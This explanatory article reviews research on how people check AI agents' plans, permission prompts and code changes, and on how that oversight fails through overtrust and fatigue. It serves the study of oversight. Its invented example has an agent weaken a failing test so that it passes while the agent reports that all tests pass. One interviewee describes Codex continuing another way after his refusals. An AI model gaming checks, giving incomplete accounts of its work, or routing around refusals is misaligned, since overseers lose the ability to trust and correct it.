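# Overtrust and review fatigue when people check AI agents' plans and code changes

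## Plans, permission prompts and code changes, and how checking them fails

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or a code editor. Most agents in commercial use leave some decisions to a person, who approves a plan, allows or refuses a risky command, and accepts the finished work or sends it back. That person's checking can go wrong through *overtrust*, which means trusting or accepting an agent's work more than its quality warrants, or through *review fatigue*, the loss of care or patience that comes from reviewing a lot of material.

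Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026 in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. All 21 kept a person somewhere in the security process, and 15 asked for approval of individual actions while the agent was running. Wang and colleagues think human involvement is necessary mainly because a request never contains everything the user wants, and even a very good model can't recover information that nobody gave it. "Fix this bug" doesn't specify which files the agent may touch, and whether "delete all .tmp files" is safe depends on how that user's project works. They also treat the adoption figures as evidence that human approval is reliable. That argument is weaker, because the figures show what companies thought prudent to ship, and the paper itself describes the current forms of human participation as broken.

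The longer agents work alone, the more people have to check. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may be because researchers got better at choosing what to delegate. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, so each researcher was responsible for about 45 hours of agent activity a day. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimates that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon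 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that progress is clearest where a program can check the answer and weaker where the work calls for judgment. Human reviewers therefore tend to be left with the work that is hard to check.

### One task, four things to check

In an invented example, a developer maintains a small theatre's booking site. Seats stay blocked when customers reserve them and never pay, so she tells a coding agent to release unpaid reservations after 30 minutes.

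The agent first proposes a *plan*, a list of steps that the user can approve or edit before the agent acts. Here the plan has five steps: find where the site stores reservations; add an expiry time to each one; write a job that runs every five minutes and deletes expired, unpaid reservations; write tests for the job; and run all the tests. Every step is sensible, but the plan doesn't cover a customer who enters her card details in the twenty-ninth minute and whose bank confirms the payment in the thirty-first. If the developer approves the plan unchanged, the site will take that customer's money and sell her seat to someone else. To prevent this, the developer has to notice that a step is missing.

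Once the agent starts work, it sends *permission prompts*, which are requests during a run for the user to allow or refuse one action. Wang and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks for a refactoring of a login module (a rewrite that leaves its behaviour unchanged) and gets dozens of prompts, one for each file written, command run or outside service called. Say the theatre job produces 24 prompts, of which 23 are harmless. The nineteenth is for the command that adds the expiry time to the database, but the command contains the address of the live database instead of the test copy. The prompt is one line long and looks much like the eighteenth. The developer may never see it, since many tools offer an "always allow" button. If the developer pressed that button for database commands at the sixth prompt, the command runs without a prompt.

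At the end she gets a *summary*, a few sentences the agent writes about what it did, and behind it the *step log*, the record of the agent's actions, reasons and screenshots, which papers often call a trace. The summary reads: "Unpaid reservations now expire after 30 minutes. All tests pass." Both sentences are true. But entry 96 of the log's 140 shows that one of the site's old tests failed after the change. That test checked that a customer who paid 45 minutes after reserving still got the seat. The agent changed 45 to 10, and the test passed.

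The code comes last. A *diff* is the line-by-line display of what a change adds and removes, and a *pull request* is a proposed change submitted for review before it goes into the project. The developer's pull request touches 11 files and adds 420 lines. One of those lines makes the new job delete every expired reservation whose status is not "paid", including those with the status "payment in progress". Another changes the 45 to a 10. A green tick appears beside the diff because all the tests passed.

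These four checks do not duplicate each other. The late-payment fault appears as an omission in the plan, one of 140 entries in the log, and a line or two of the 420 in the diff, but no permission prompt shows it. The command on the live database appears in a prompt before it runs and in the log afterward, but a diff of the code might not show it. A developer who stops reading prompts because she plans to review the code carefully at the end gives up her only chance to prevent that command from running.

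Products give these checks different names. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026) lists a plan command and a code-review command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and review panes in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also lists background sessions and teams of agents working in parallel, which may leave one person responsible for several tasks at once.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

*Trust* is how far a developer believes that the agent's work is good. *Reliance* is whether she accepts, changes or rejects that work. Trust and reliance often don't match, and a rise in one need not mean a rise in the other. A developer who thinks poorly of the agent may still merge its code because the fix is due that day, and one who thinks highly of it may still read every line because her employer requires it. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people and reliance by watching them.

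*Calibrated trust*, in the sense that matters for review, means trusting the output when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong. This requires telling good output from bad, which is harder than having an accurate opinion of the agent in general. Suppose a developer knows that 95 in 100 of the agent's changes are sound, and so accepts them all. Her opinion of the agent is accurate, but she accepts five faulty changes in every 100.

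*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, instead of checking for oneself. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) gives programming examples of both forms. An error of commission is accepting something wrong that the machine proposed, such as a routine that duplicates one the project already has. An error of omission is overlooking a problem because the machine did not raise it, such as a missing test or missing code for an unusual case. The theatre's late payer is an example of the second. A reviewer can find an error of commission by looking closely at what is on the screen, but finding an omission requires an independent idea of what should be there.

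### Never checking, being persuaded, and checking less

It is common to call all bad reviewing rubber-stamping. That word runs together at least three failures with different causes.

A reviewer may open a pull request, see the green tick and approve it eight seconds later without checking the code. Clicking "Always allow" makes the same decision in advance for a whole class of actions. Wang and colleagues point out that these clicks only widen what the agent may do, because no product they examined has a principled way to narrow it again. Not checking is sometimes reasonable, for instance with a throwaway script, but it becomes a failure when the reviewer, or someone who depends on her, counts the approval as a check.

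A reviewer may also read everything and be persuaded that faulty work is correct. Spinellis suggests why this could happen easily with AI-written code. People who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first, or the change won't work. He calls this a built-in control gate. When an agent writes the change and the tests pass, nothing shows whether the reviewer understands what she is approving, and she may sincerely believe that she does. In research on the *illusion of explanatory depth*, students thought they understood devices such as can openers and photocopiers much better than their explanations showed. Spinellis adds that a language model's faulty code looks like correct code because the model produces the most probable continuation of a text, whereas a reviewer can often spot a human colleague's slip just by thinking about the problem differently.

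The step from photocopiers to code is his conjecture (he says it "could well apply"), and his note reports no measurements of code reviewers. Clear code, passing tests and a lucid summary usually do go with good work, so it is reasonable for a reviewer to take them as evidence. They stop being evidence only when a faulty change would have come with them too, as the theatre's did.

Finally, a reviewer may check well at first and less well as time goes on. *Approval fatigue* means that people approve permission prompts with less and less scrutiny because there are so many. Wang and colleagues say that users turn into "OK-button machines". *Review fatigue* is the wider term and also covers long diffs, logs and queues of pull requests. Psychologists distinguish two processes that may be at work, the vigilance decrement (a fall in the detection of rare signals over a period of watching) and habituation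 (a weakening response to something that has repeatedly proved harmless). In the theatre case, the developer reads the third prompt properly but barely reads the nineteenth.

The remedies differ too. Making the approve button wait ten seconds might help someone who never looked. It won't help someone who spent half an hour on the 420 lines and found them convincing; she needs a reason to doubt them, or a source of information other than the agent. Someone who read the third prompt but not the nineteenth would mostly benefit from fewer prompts. Spinellis ends by advising reviewers to try to be even more vigilant, which is reasonable advice for one person on one afternoon, but reviewers' vigilance runs out over 24 prompts.

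### Catch rate and false rejection rate

Measuring how well a reviewer checks an agent's work takes two numbers. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty items that she rejects or corrects, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of sound items that she rejects or needlessly changes. Organisations more often have the approval rate, because the software records every click on the approve button, but that rate alone does not show how carefully people review.

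Suppose that the developer reviews 100 changes, that 5 of them are faulty, and that she approves 93. She has refused 7. Two very different reviewers fit that description:

| | Faulty changes refused | Sound changes refused | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every fault | 5 of 5 | 2 of 95 | 100% | 2.1% |
| Finds none | 0 of 5 | 7 of 95 | 0% | 7.4% |

Somebody who refused seven changes by drawing lots would also approve 93, and would on average stop about a third of one fault.

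In general, if *p* is the share of changes that are faulty, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate, then

approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*.

With *p* at 0.05 and an approval rate of 0.93, this comes to 0.05*c* + 0.95*f* = 0.07. Every catch rate *c* from 0 to 100% satisfies this equation for some value of *f*. An approval rate can at most set an upper limit on the catch rate. If the developer had approved 98 of the 100 changes, she would have refused only 2, so at least 3 of the 5 faults would have got through. But working this out requires knowing that there were 5 faults, and in ordinary work nobody knows the number. The same is true of permission prompts, for which 93% is a reported approval rate.

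The catch rate can mislead on its own, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault but has a false rejection rate of 100%. It can also overstate how well reviewers find faults. If the developer rejects the theatre change because she dislikes the variable names, that counts as a catch even though she never thought of the late payer, and the fault may well return in the next version. A stricter count would also consider the reason for the rejection. Both counts require knowing which items were faulty, and the most direct way to know is to plant the faults deliberately. A planted fault is called a *seeded error*.

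## Approving a plan before the agent starts

The theatre developer's first chance to stop the late-payment fault comes when the agent shows her its five-step plan. The agent hasn't touched the code yet, so she could correct the plan in one sentence. Builders of coding agents have started to make plan review a separate stage. The agent in *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) originally began editing files as soon as it received a request, but developers with complex or high-stakes tasks wanted to check its strategy first. The team therefore added a planning mode, in which the user can change or reject the plan before the agent does anything. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a separate planner that has no tools for changing files. It drafts the plan, and the user approves it or sends it back with comments.

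*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reports practical reasons for planning first. One developer reviews the plan because a vague request can otherwise lead to a lot of work and expense. Another finds code much easier to review when it started from their own specification. These are good reasons to ask for a plan, but reviewing it only helps if people notice when it is wrong. The experiments that measured whether they do, using errands, writing tasks and a puzzle about a robot, did not have encouraging results.

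### Six errands, three flawed plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked through six everyday errands with an AI assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and acted only in a simulation. For each errand, the assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps with sub-steps, then turned each numbered step into one action. The plans for three errands had a fault: making two currency transactions, repaying a credit card and getting a television repaired. The plans for a weekday alarm, a pair of flights and a trip to Japan were sound. People in a small pilot study had rated the three errands with faulty plans as riskier.

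The experiment had a two-by-two design, with 60 to 64 people in each group. About half the participants could edit the plan by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps, and the rest could not change it. Within each half, some participants supervised the execution, approving or correcting each action, and others only received the result.

For each errand, participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers graded the plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that it covered every requirement and gave all the necessary details. They then scored each answer for calibrated trust (CT):

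CT = I(trust = yes, quality = 5) + I(trust = no, quality < 5)

Participants scored 1 for trusting a top-grade plan or distrusting any other plan, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.51 in the group that neither edited nor supervised and 0.50 in each of the other three. He and colleagues had predicted that editing would make people more critical of the plan, but it didn't.

An average calibration score of one half could come from people who are unsure about every plan and guess, or from people who trust nearly everything. The results for the 63 people who could neither edit nor supervise make it possible to tell which. For a sound plan, the share who trusted it equals the calibration score. For a flawed plan, it equals one minus the score, because the right answer was "no".

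| Errand | Fault in the plan | Trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Two transactions in one step | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card | No step to find the full card number | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | A last step that matches no available action | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm | None | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | None | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the sound ones. If people had rejected every plan they didn't trust, this group would have caught 14% of the flawed plans and wrongly rejected 13% of the sound ones, about the same as rejecting plans at random. The participants scored one half because half the plans were sound. If five of the six had been flawed, the same rates of trust would have given them a score of about 0.26. People who could not edit the plans but did supervise the execution trusted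 89% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones. Across all four groups, the correlation between a plan's grade and whether people trusted it was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

The last column of the table complicates this result. The question was about the outcome, but the researchers scored the answers against the plan's grade. The flawed credit card plan still led to a correct outcome 78% of the time, so many people who trusted it lost a point for a correct prediction. The trip plan was sound, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request, so people who trusted the plan usually gained a point for a wrong prediction. Scoring against actual outcomes would have changed the results for both errands. This problem doesn't affect the currency errand, because 89% of the group trusted a plan that failed every time.

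### Two transactions in one step

The currency request was to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan had two numbered steps, the first of which was to log in. Step 2, "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", had one set of sub-steps for buying the euros and another for selling the dollars, with the right amounts and a confirmation at the end of each. But the assistant performed only one action per numbered step, so it logged in, bought the euros and never sold the dollars.

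The plan covered everything in the request, so comparing the two would not have revealed the fault. To find and fix it, participants had to remember from the tutorial that the assistant performed one action per step, then split step 2 in two, and few did. When participants could edit the plan, the share of correct outcomes rose from 0% to 10% in the group that only edited and to 13% in the group that also supervised.

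This fault may have been a quirk of the study's software, and a current agent would probably carry out both transactions from the same plan. Even so, a plan can often be complete as written and fail because of something outside it, as the theatre plan does when a bank confirms a payment late. The credit card request gave only the last five digits of the card, and the plan had no step for looking up the rest.

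He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because they were plausible. All the plans had a clear, logical structure and covered most of the request. "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement", one participant wrote. Another found the planning difficult and mostly left the plans unchanged because they "looked fine". The experiment didn't vary how plausible the plans looked, so it didn't test this explanation. Participants also had little at stake, with a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan and each correct result. People moving their own savings would probably read more slowly.

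### Editing a sound plan can spoil it

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Together they used the delete button 394 times, added 183 steps and split 126. On average, however, the plans got worse. The mean grade was 3.8 in the groups that couldn't edit, and 3.6 and 3.7 in the groups that could.

Editing mostly harmed the plans that had no flaws. The alarm plan was graded 5.0 as the assistant wrote it, but 4.3 in one editing group and 4.8 in the other. The alarm task ended correctly 95% and 89% of the time in the two groups that left the plan alone, and 75% and 82% of the time in the two that could edit it. The flight and trip plans also got lower grades after editing. Among the flawed plans, only the currency plan improved. The repair plan got slightly worse, although deleting its unnecessary last step would have fixed it.

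The alarm plan shows how a correct step can look wrong. Its first heading was "Set the alarm for every day", though the request was for weekdays only, and the sub-step underneath correctly specified Monday to Friday. Participants who read only the heading might have "fixed" it, though this is a guess. Deleting a step also deleted its sub-steps, so one hasty click could remove details the assistant needed. A developer editing a plan for her own codebase would probably do less harm, because she knows the codebase better than these participants knew the assistant. But this kind of false rejection can be worse than refusing the plan outright, because the agent then carries out the damaged version.

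Participants who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who both edited and supervised had the heaviest workload. The researchers paid that group for ten extra minutes. It completed 56% of its errands correctly, against 54% in the group that did neither, a difference too small to count as an effect. Supervising the execution clearly helped on one errand, the trip to Japan. When people could see and correct the assistant's choice of itinerary, the trip came out right about 23% of the time instead of 6%. Even then, about three in four people approved a wrong itinerary with the request in front of them.

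### Making the reader answer a question first

If people accept plausible plans without examining them, designers could add a *forcing question*, which users must answer about the plan before they can continue. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and compulsory pauses also make people stop and think. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions about plans on 214 people, who each did five writing tasks with an AI tool.

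GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, had written the plans and drafts in advance, so all participants judged the same material. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error. One had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, and one had irrelevant steps. In the task with the wrong step, participants had to report on user reviews of a note-taking app. Many reviews complained about unreliable syncing and vanishing reminders. The wrong step, step 5, was to "Emphasize commonly cited positives and prioritize general usability improvements", and the resulting draft described a popular app with "minor friction points". The other steps, such as grouping the feedback and choosing quotations, were sensible.

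Participants saw the plan and then the draft, rated how ready they were for use, and went through one of four procedures:

- The assumptions group (45 people) picked at least one step of the plan and said what the AI had assumed in proposing it, either from a short list of options or in their own words.
- The what-if group (50 people) chose the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed.
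- A third group (59 people) answered both questions, with the assumptions question first.
- The control group (60 people) clicked a button marked "Proceed".

Everyone then rated the plan and draft again and wrote feedback. The researchers compared this feedback with the planted errors and counted accepting faulty work as overreliance.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small (0.19 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1). No other difference in overreliance between groups was significant, including the one between the assumptions group and the people who just clicked "Proceed". According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the results show only that it worked better than the what-if question, not that it worked better than asking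 nothing. Participants rated the two questions together as the most helpful, but that combination didn't significantly reduce overreliance either.

An appendix to the paper makes the result harder to interpret. There Ghosh and colleagues fit a statistical model that adjusts for differences between tasks and for participants' thinking styles and experience with AI. It estimates the chance that a person judged the AI's work correctly, and the order of the groups comes out exactly reversed:

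| Group | Rank in raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 (highest) | 33% |
| Both questions | 2 | 42% |
| No question | 3 | 52% |
| What-if | 4 (lowest) | 58% |

Taken at face value, the adjusted result is that the assumptions question reduced the odds of a correct judgment to 0.45 times the odds with no question (p = 0.002). But the paper calls the adjusted figures consistent with the raw ones, and in places it interprets the low odds ratio as a low rate of mistakes.

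The most likely explanation is that the model predicted wrong judgments and the paper labelled them as right ones. Other results in the appendix fit this. People did worse on the three tasks with seeded errors in the raw data, but better on those tasks in the model. The model also shows open-minded participants judging less accurately than others, which would be strange unless the scale is reversed. If it is, the adjusted analysis favours asking about assumptions over asking no question. But the appendix contradicts itself on this comparison too, because a separate test of the same two groups gives p = 0.33. Until somebody reanalyses the data, the experiment offers only weak support for asking about assumptions and no reason to prefer a what-if question.

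The researchers also interviewed 12 other people as they worked, and the interviews suggest how the assumptions question might help. Only four started with the plan, while five went straight to the draft and three used the plan mainly for reference. The forcing questions led people to return to steps they had skipped and to the source material. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. When the assumptions question appeared, they went back to one step and realised that the AI had assumed information the source didn't contain.

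Unlike a developer who approves a plan before the agent starts, these participants had the finished draft next to the plan, so they could see what the faulty step had led to.

### A puzzle in which people could tell good plans from bad

People sometimes judge plans better than this. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. Some plans came from a conventional search program that was always right. Others came from GPT-4o, and half of those were wrong. Before learning whether a plan was right, participants rated their trust in the search program at 5.68 on average and their trust in GPT-4o at 3.97, on a scale of 1 to 7. They correctly judged whether GPT-4o's plans were right 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

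Chen and colleagues conclude that correctness is the main source of trust. Their design somewhat favours that conclusion, because participants learned after each plan from these two planners whether it had been right, so they had some experience of the planner by the second plan. People also scored higher on the search program's plans (1.76 of 2, p = 0.071), but all of those were correct, so someone who accepted every plan without reading it would have scored 2. The 76% is better evidence, because nobody could reach it by accepting everything.

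Participants could check the robot's plan because everything they needed was on the screen. They saw where the robot and the balls started and had to end up. The robot could only move, pick up and drop, and each action had fixed conditions. For example, it could pick up a ball only if it was in the same room and had a free gripper. A reader can track where the robot is and what it is holding, then compare the final state with the goal. A mistake shows up as a contradiction, such as the robot leaving room 1 when it is in room 3. In the theatre plan, "delete expired, unpaid reservations" has no such conditions. The developer's goal, that anyone who pays keeps the seat, isn't written down anywhere, so a reviewer has nothing to check the step against.

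One alternative version of the GPT-4o planner let participants choose a line from which GPT-4o would rewrite the plan. They judged 1.38 of 2 plans correctly on average, and their trust after the rewrite was 4.45, compared with 3.85 for the basic planner. With only 30 people, neither accuracy nor trust differed significantly from the basic planner, but the researchers suspect that some participants assumed a revised plan must be a corrected one. Another version added an explanation to each plan, and accuracy rose to 1.76 of 2 (p = 0.020). However, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and each one disclosed whether the plan was right before the participant decided. This version therefore tested whether people would accept a correct answer they had been given, and they still got about one judgment in eight wrong.

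### Plans in coding work

Several studies from 2026 of how developers use plans with coding agents rely on interviews, surveys, project files and builders' own accounts, so they describe developers' habits but don't measure how often developers catch errors in plans.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is the most detailed study. It draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. Many planned with the agent, partly to reduce later review and repairs. One described how literally an agent can take a plan. If the plan is to travel from X to Y with a break at T, the agent writes code that always stops at T, but the developer also wanted a setting for the length of the stop, which the plan hadn't mentioned.

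Five of the 17 also assumed that the agent had followed its plan, so if the plan looked good, they took the output to be good too. This lets a mistake made at the approval stage carry over into the review of the finished work. The errands experiment shows that the assumption was unreliable with an older model. Of 717 cases in which He and colleagues gave the plan the top grade, 235 still ended in a wrong result. Newer agents execute far more reliably, but they may also change the plan along the way. In the terminal design, an agent that runs into a surprise, such as a failing test that points to a deeper problem, can call the planner again for a revised plan.

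People who are careful at one checkpoint are not necessarily careful at the others. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 202 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not significant. These figures are self-reported, but developers have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness. At Zup, developers typically began by confirming every edit and command, then moved to an autonomous mode as they grew more confident, so the plan may become the last thing they approve before the work is done.

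*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who have agents identify the assumptions and gaps in a plan before execution, or who ask two models for plans and compare where they differ. A second plan gives the developer something to check the first against, but two models can miss the same problem, especially when both work from the same incomplete request.

### Older models, similar readers

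GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o are several generations behind the models in current agents, so some of the numbers are obsolete. In the errands experiment, nearly half the failures that followed a top-grade plan happened because GPT-3.5-turbo didn't produce a valid action at some point, which should be rare now. The fault in the currency plan depended on that assistant's rule of one action per step. Current agents also write fewer bad plans and can repair some gaps while they work.

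The findings about the readers should hold up better. The choice of model has little effect on whether someone notices that step 5 leaves out the complaints, and GPT-4o wrote that step because the researchers had asked for an error. Plans from newer models are probably at least as well organised, so they give readers no new reason for suspicion. If anything, fewer faults make it seem wiser to trust every plan, and many of the remaining gaps will probably still come from details missing from the request.

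### How to read a plan

No experiment has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step of it answers a failure that one of the studies found.

Before opening the plan, it helps to restate the request in your own words, including what must still be true when the work is done. The robot puzzle was checkable largely because the goal was on the screen, and writing down the goal of an ordinary task provides some of the same help. Someone who had noted "two transactions" before reading the currency plan could at least have compared that number with the two numbered steps, one of which was only a login. Restating the request first also keeps the plan from shaping your idea of what the task requires. Seven of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed looked at the source material only after the AI's plan and draft had appeared. For the theatre, the restatement might be that unpaid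 seats become free after 30 minutes and anyone who pays keeps the seat.

The reviewer can then look for missing and merged steps by matching each part of the restated request to the step that delivers it, and checking whether any step combines two pieces of work. The credit card plan lacked a step, and the currency plan merged two. For code, *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) reports that the plans developers keep in open-source projects most often contain implementation steps, the files or locations involved, and tests. A plan without one of these is probably too vague to work from, so looking for them is a quick preliminary check. The theatre plan would fail because it names no files. A version that named every file would pass, but the late payer's seat would still be sold, so the reviewer still needs to compare the plan with the request.

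Next, it helps to write down what each important step assumes, starting with any step that deletes or overwrites something. The evidence for this is the experiment's assumptions question, so the doubts about that experiment apply here too. Writing the list yourself is better than choosing from options, because GPT-4o supplied the options in the experiment and a model may not list an assumption it has overlooked. In the theatre plan, "delete expired, unpaid reservations" assumes that every reservation is either paid or abandoned. Writing that down gives the developer a good chance of thinking of a payment that is still going through.

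Finally, it is better to leave sound steps alone. The alarm plan was correct until people edited it. A reasonable rule is to change a step only if you can name the part of the request that it fails. If a step merely looks odd, you can ask the agent about it, as one developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did with questions like "why do you think we need two classes?" Asking takes little effort and leaves the plan intact. The theatre developer needs to change only one step, adding an instruction to keep any reservation whose payment is in progress, and she can approve the other four as they stand.

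## Deciding how often the agent must stop and ask

After approving the plan, the theatre developer still has to decide which of the agent's actions need her permission. The cautious rule is to ask before any action that could change something. Claude Code followed this rule by default when Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) appeared in March, asking before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). In the theatre job, such a rule produces 24 prompts, each a chance for the developer to stop a mistake if she reads it.

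### What people do with frequent prompts

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic cites the figure while discussing approval fatigue, but a high approval rate alone doesn't show fatigue, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of prompts if one command in 500 were dangerous. The figure also excludes actions that users had allowed in advance.

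In newer figures from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans they are shown. People evidently engage more with plans, although a rejection may only mean that the user wanted something else. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

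To measure the catch rate, which the evidence above does not show, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was lower among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

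The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers at work would probably do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. It doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands. But the commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them easier to catch than the wrong database address in the theatre's nineteenth prompt.

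*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Inadequate human review was among the causes in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions go through automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do; six reports involved both.

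Careful reading would not have prevented some of the 31. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows everything the script does. Zhong and colleagues also describe a build command that runs a malicious component, which then reads the user's login key. The prompt would show only the build command.

These counts can't show how dangerous automatic approval is, because nobody knows how much work ran that way without trouble. People who caught a bad command also had less reason to report it. Review was seldom the only factor, since the model's own mistakes contributed to 168 of the reports and failures in the surrounding software to 218.

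In Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners describe their own habits. The researchers interviewed 18 people who used agents in software work and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skim them.
- 20.6% said they approve by default.
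- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

The researchers point out that the last figure is probably too low because people were reporting on their own behaviour. But of the 107 people, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This protects them only if the dangerous request looks unusual, and the theatre's request doesn't.

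Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. After one interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected his refusals.

Researchers saw similar behaviour long before agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) summarises older studies, which found that few people paid attention to permission screens when installing software, that people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate, and that the effect of browser warnings depended strongly on their design. Repeated exposure to warnings also weakened people's attention. In a related finding from code review, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) reports that reviewers approved more of agents' pull requests as they gained experience. Agent prompts can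 also be harder to judge than browser warnings, which usually concern the page in front of the reader, because whether an agent's command is safe may depend on something it did twenty steps earlier.

### Placing checks to save time

If asking before every action fails, the obvious alternative is to let the agent run and check at a few chosen points. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where those points should go. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including booking travel, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. People usually dealt with errors in the same order:

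1. *Confirmation*: the user compares the current result with what they expected.
2. *Diagnosis*: if something is wrong, they go through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first bad one.
3. *Correction*: they tell the agent how to fix that step.
4. *Redo*: the agent repeats the work from there.

Each check adds confirmation time, but longer gaps between checks lead to longer diagnosis and more work to redo when something goes wrong. The model finds the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

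Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. Let *k* be the time to confirm a result, *d* the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, *e* the time to explain the correction, *r* the time the agent takes to redo one step, and *a* the probability that the agent gets a step right. Zhou and colleagues let these values differ from step to step. If they are constant, the formula becomes

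T(i, j) = k + a^(j−i) · V(j) + Σ a^(m−i−1) · (1 − a) · [(m − i)·d + e + (j − m + 1)·r + V(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. V(j) is the expected time from step *j* to the end under the best schedule. The user always pays *k*. With probability a^(j−i) every step since the last check was right, and only V(j) remains. Otherwise step *m* was the first to go wrong, so the user inspects *m* − *i* steps and explains the fix, the agent redoes everything from *m* to *j*, and the process continues from step *m* − 1. A computer can solve this by starting at the last step and working backwards.

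In an invented two-step task, confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing one takes 60. The agent gets each step right 80% of the time. The example omits the correction time *e* because every mistake needs one correction under any confirmation schedule.

If the user has verified step 1, the expected time for step 2 is T = 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 60 + T), which gives 28.75 seconds. Checking after each step therefore costs twice that, or 57.5 seconds. If the user checks only at the end, then

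T = 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 120 + T) + 0.16 × (10 + 60 + 28.75),

which comes to 63.5 seconds. The first bracket covers a mistake in step 1, which spoils both steps, and the second covers a mistake in step 2. Now suppose the agent is right 95% of the time:

| Agent's accuracy per step | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57.5 seconds | 63.5 seconds |
| 95% | 27.9 seconds | 21.3 seconds |

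Intermediate checks become less worthwhile as the agent gets more accurate. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a 16-step task. When the agent was right 70% of the time or less, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. At 99%, it had a single check at the end.

They then tested the model on 48 people from a university community. Each participant supervised a simulated agent in three kinds of task (shopping, image editing and Overcooked), once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the intermediate checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds with the single final check. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

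The saving depended on where the researchers had put the error. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late. So the 13.54% saving partly reflects the mix of error positions, and checks would save little or no time with an agent that mostly fails near the end. But each confirmation took 38% less time with intermediate checks, because people had only the latest steps to think about. Shorter confirmations would be useful even if the total time stayed the same.

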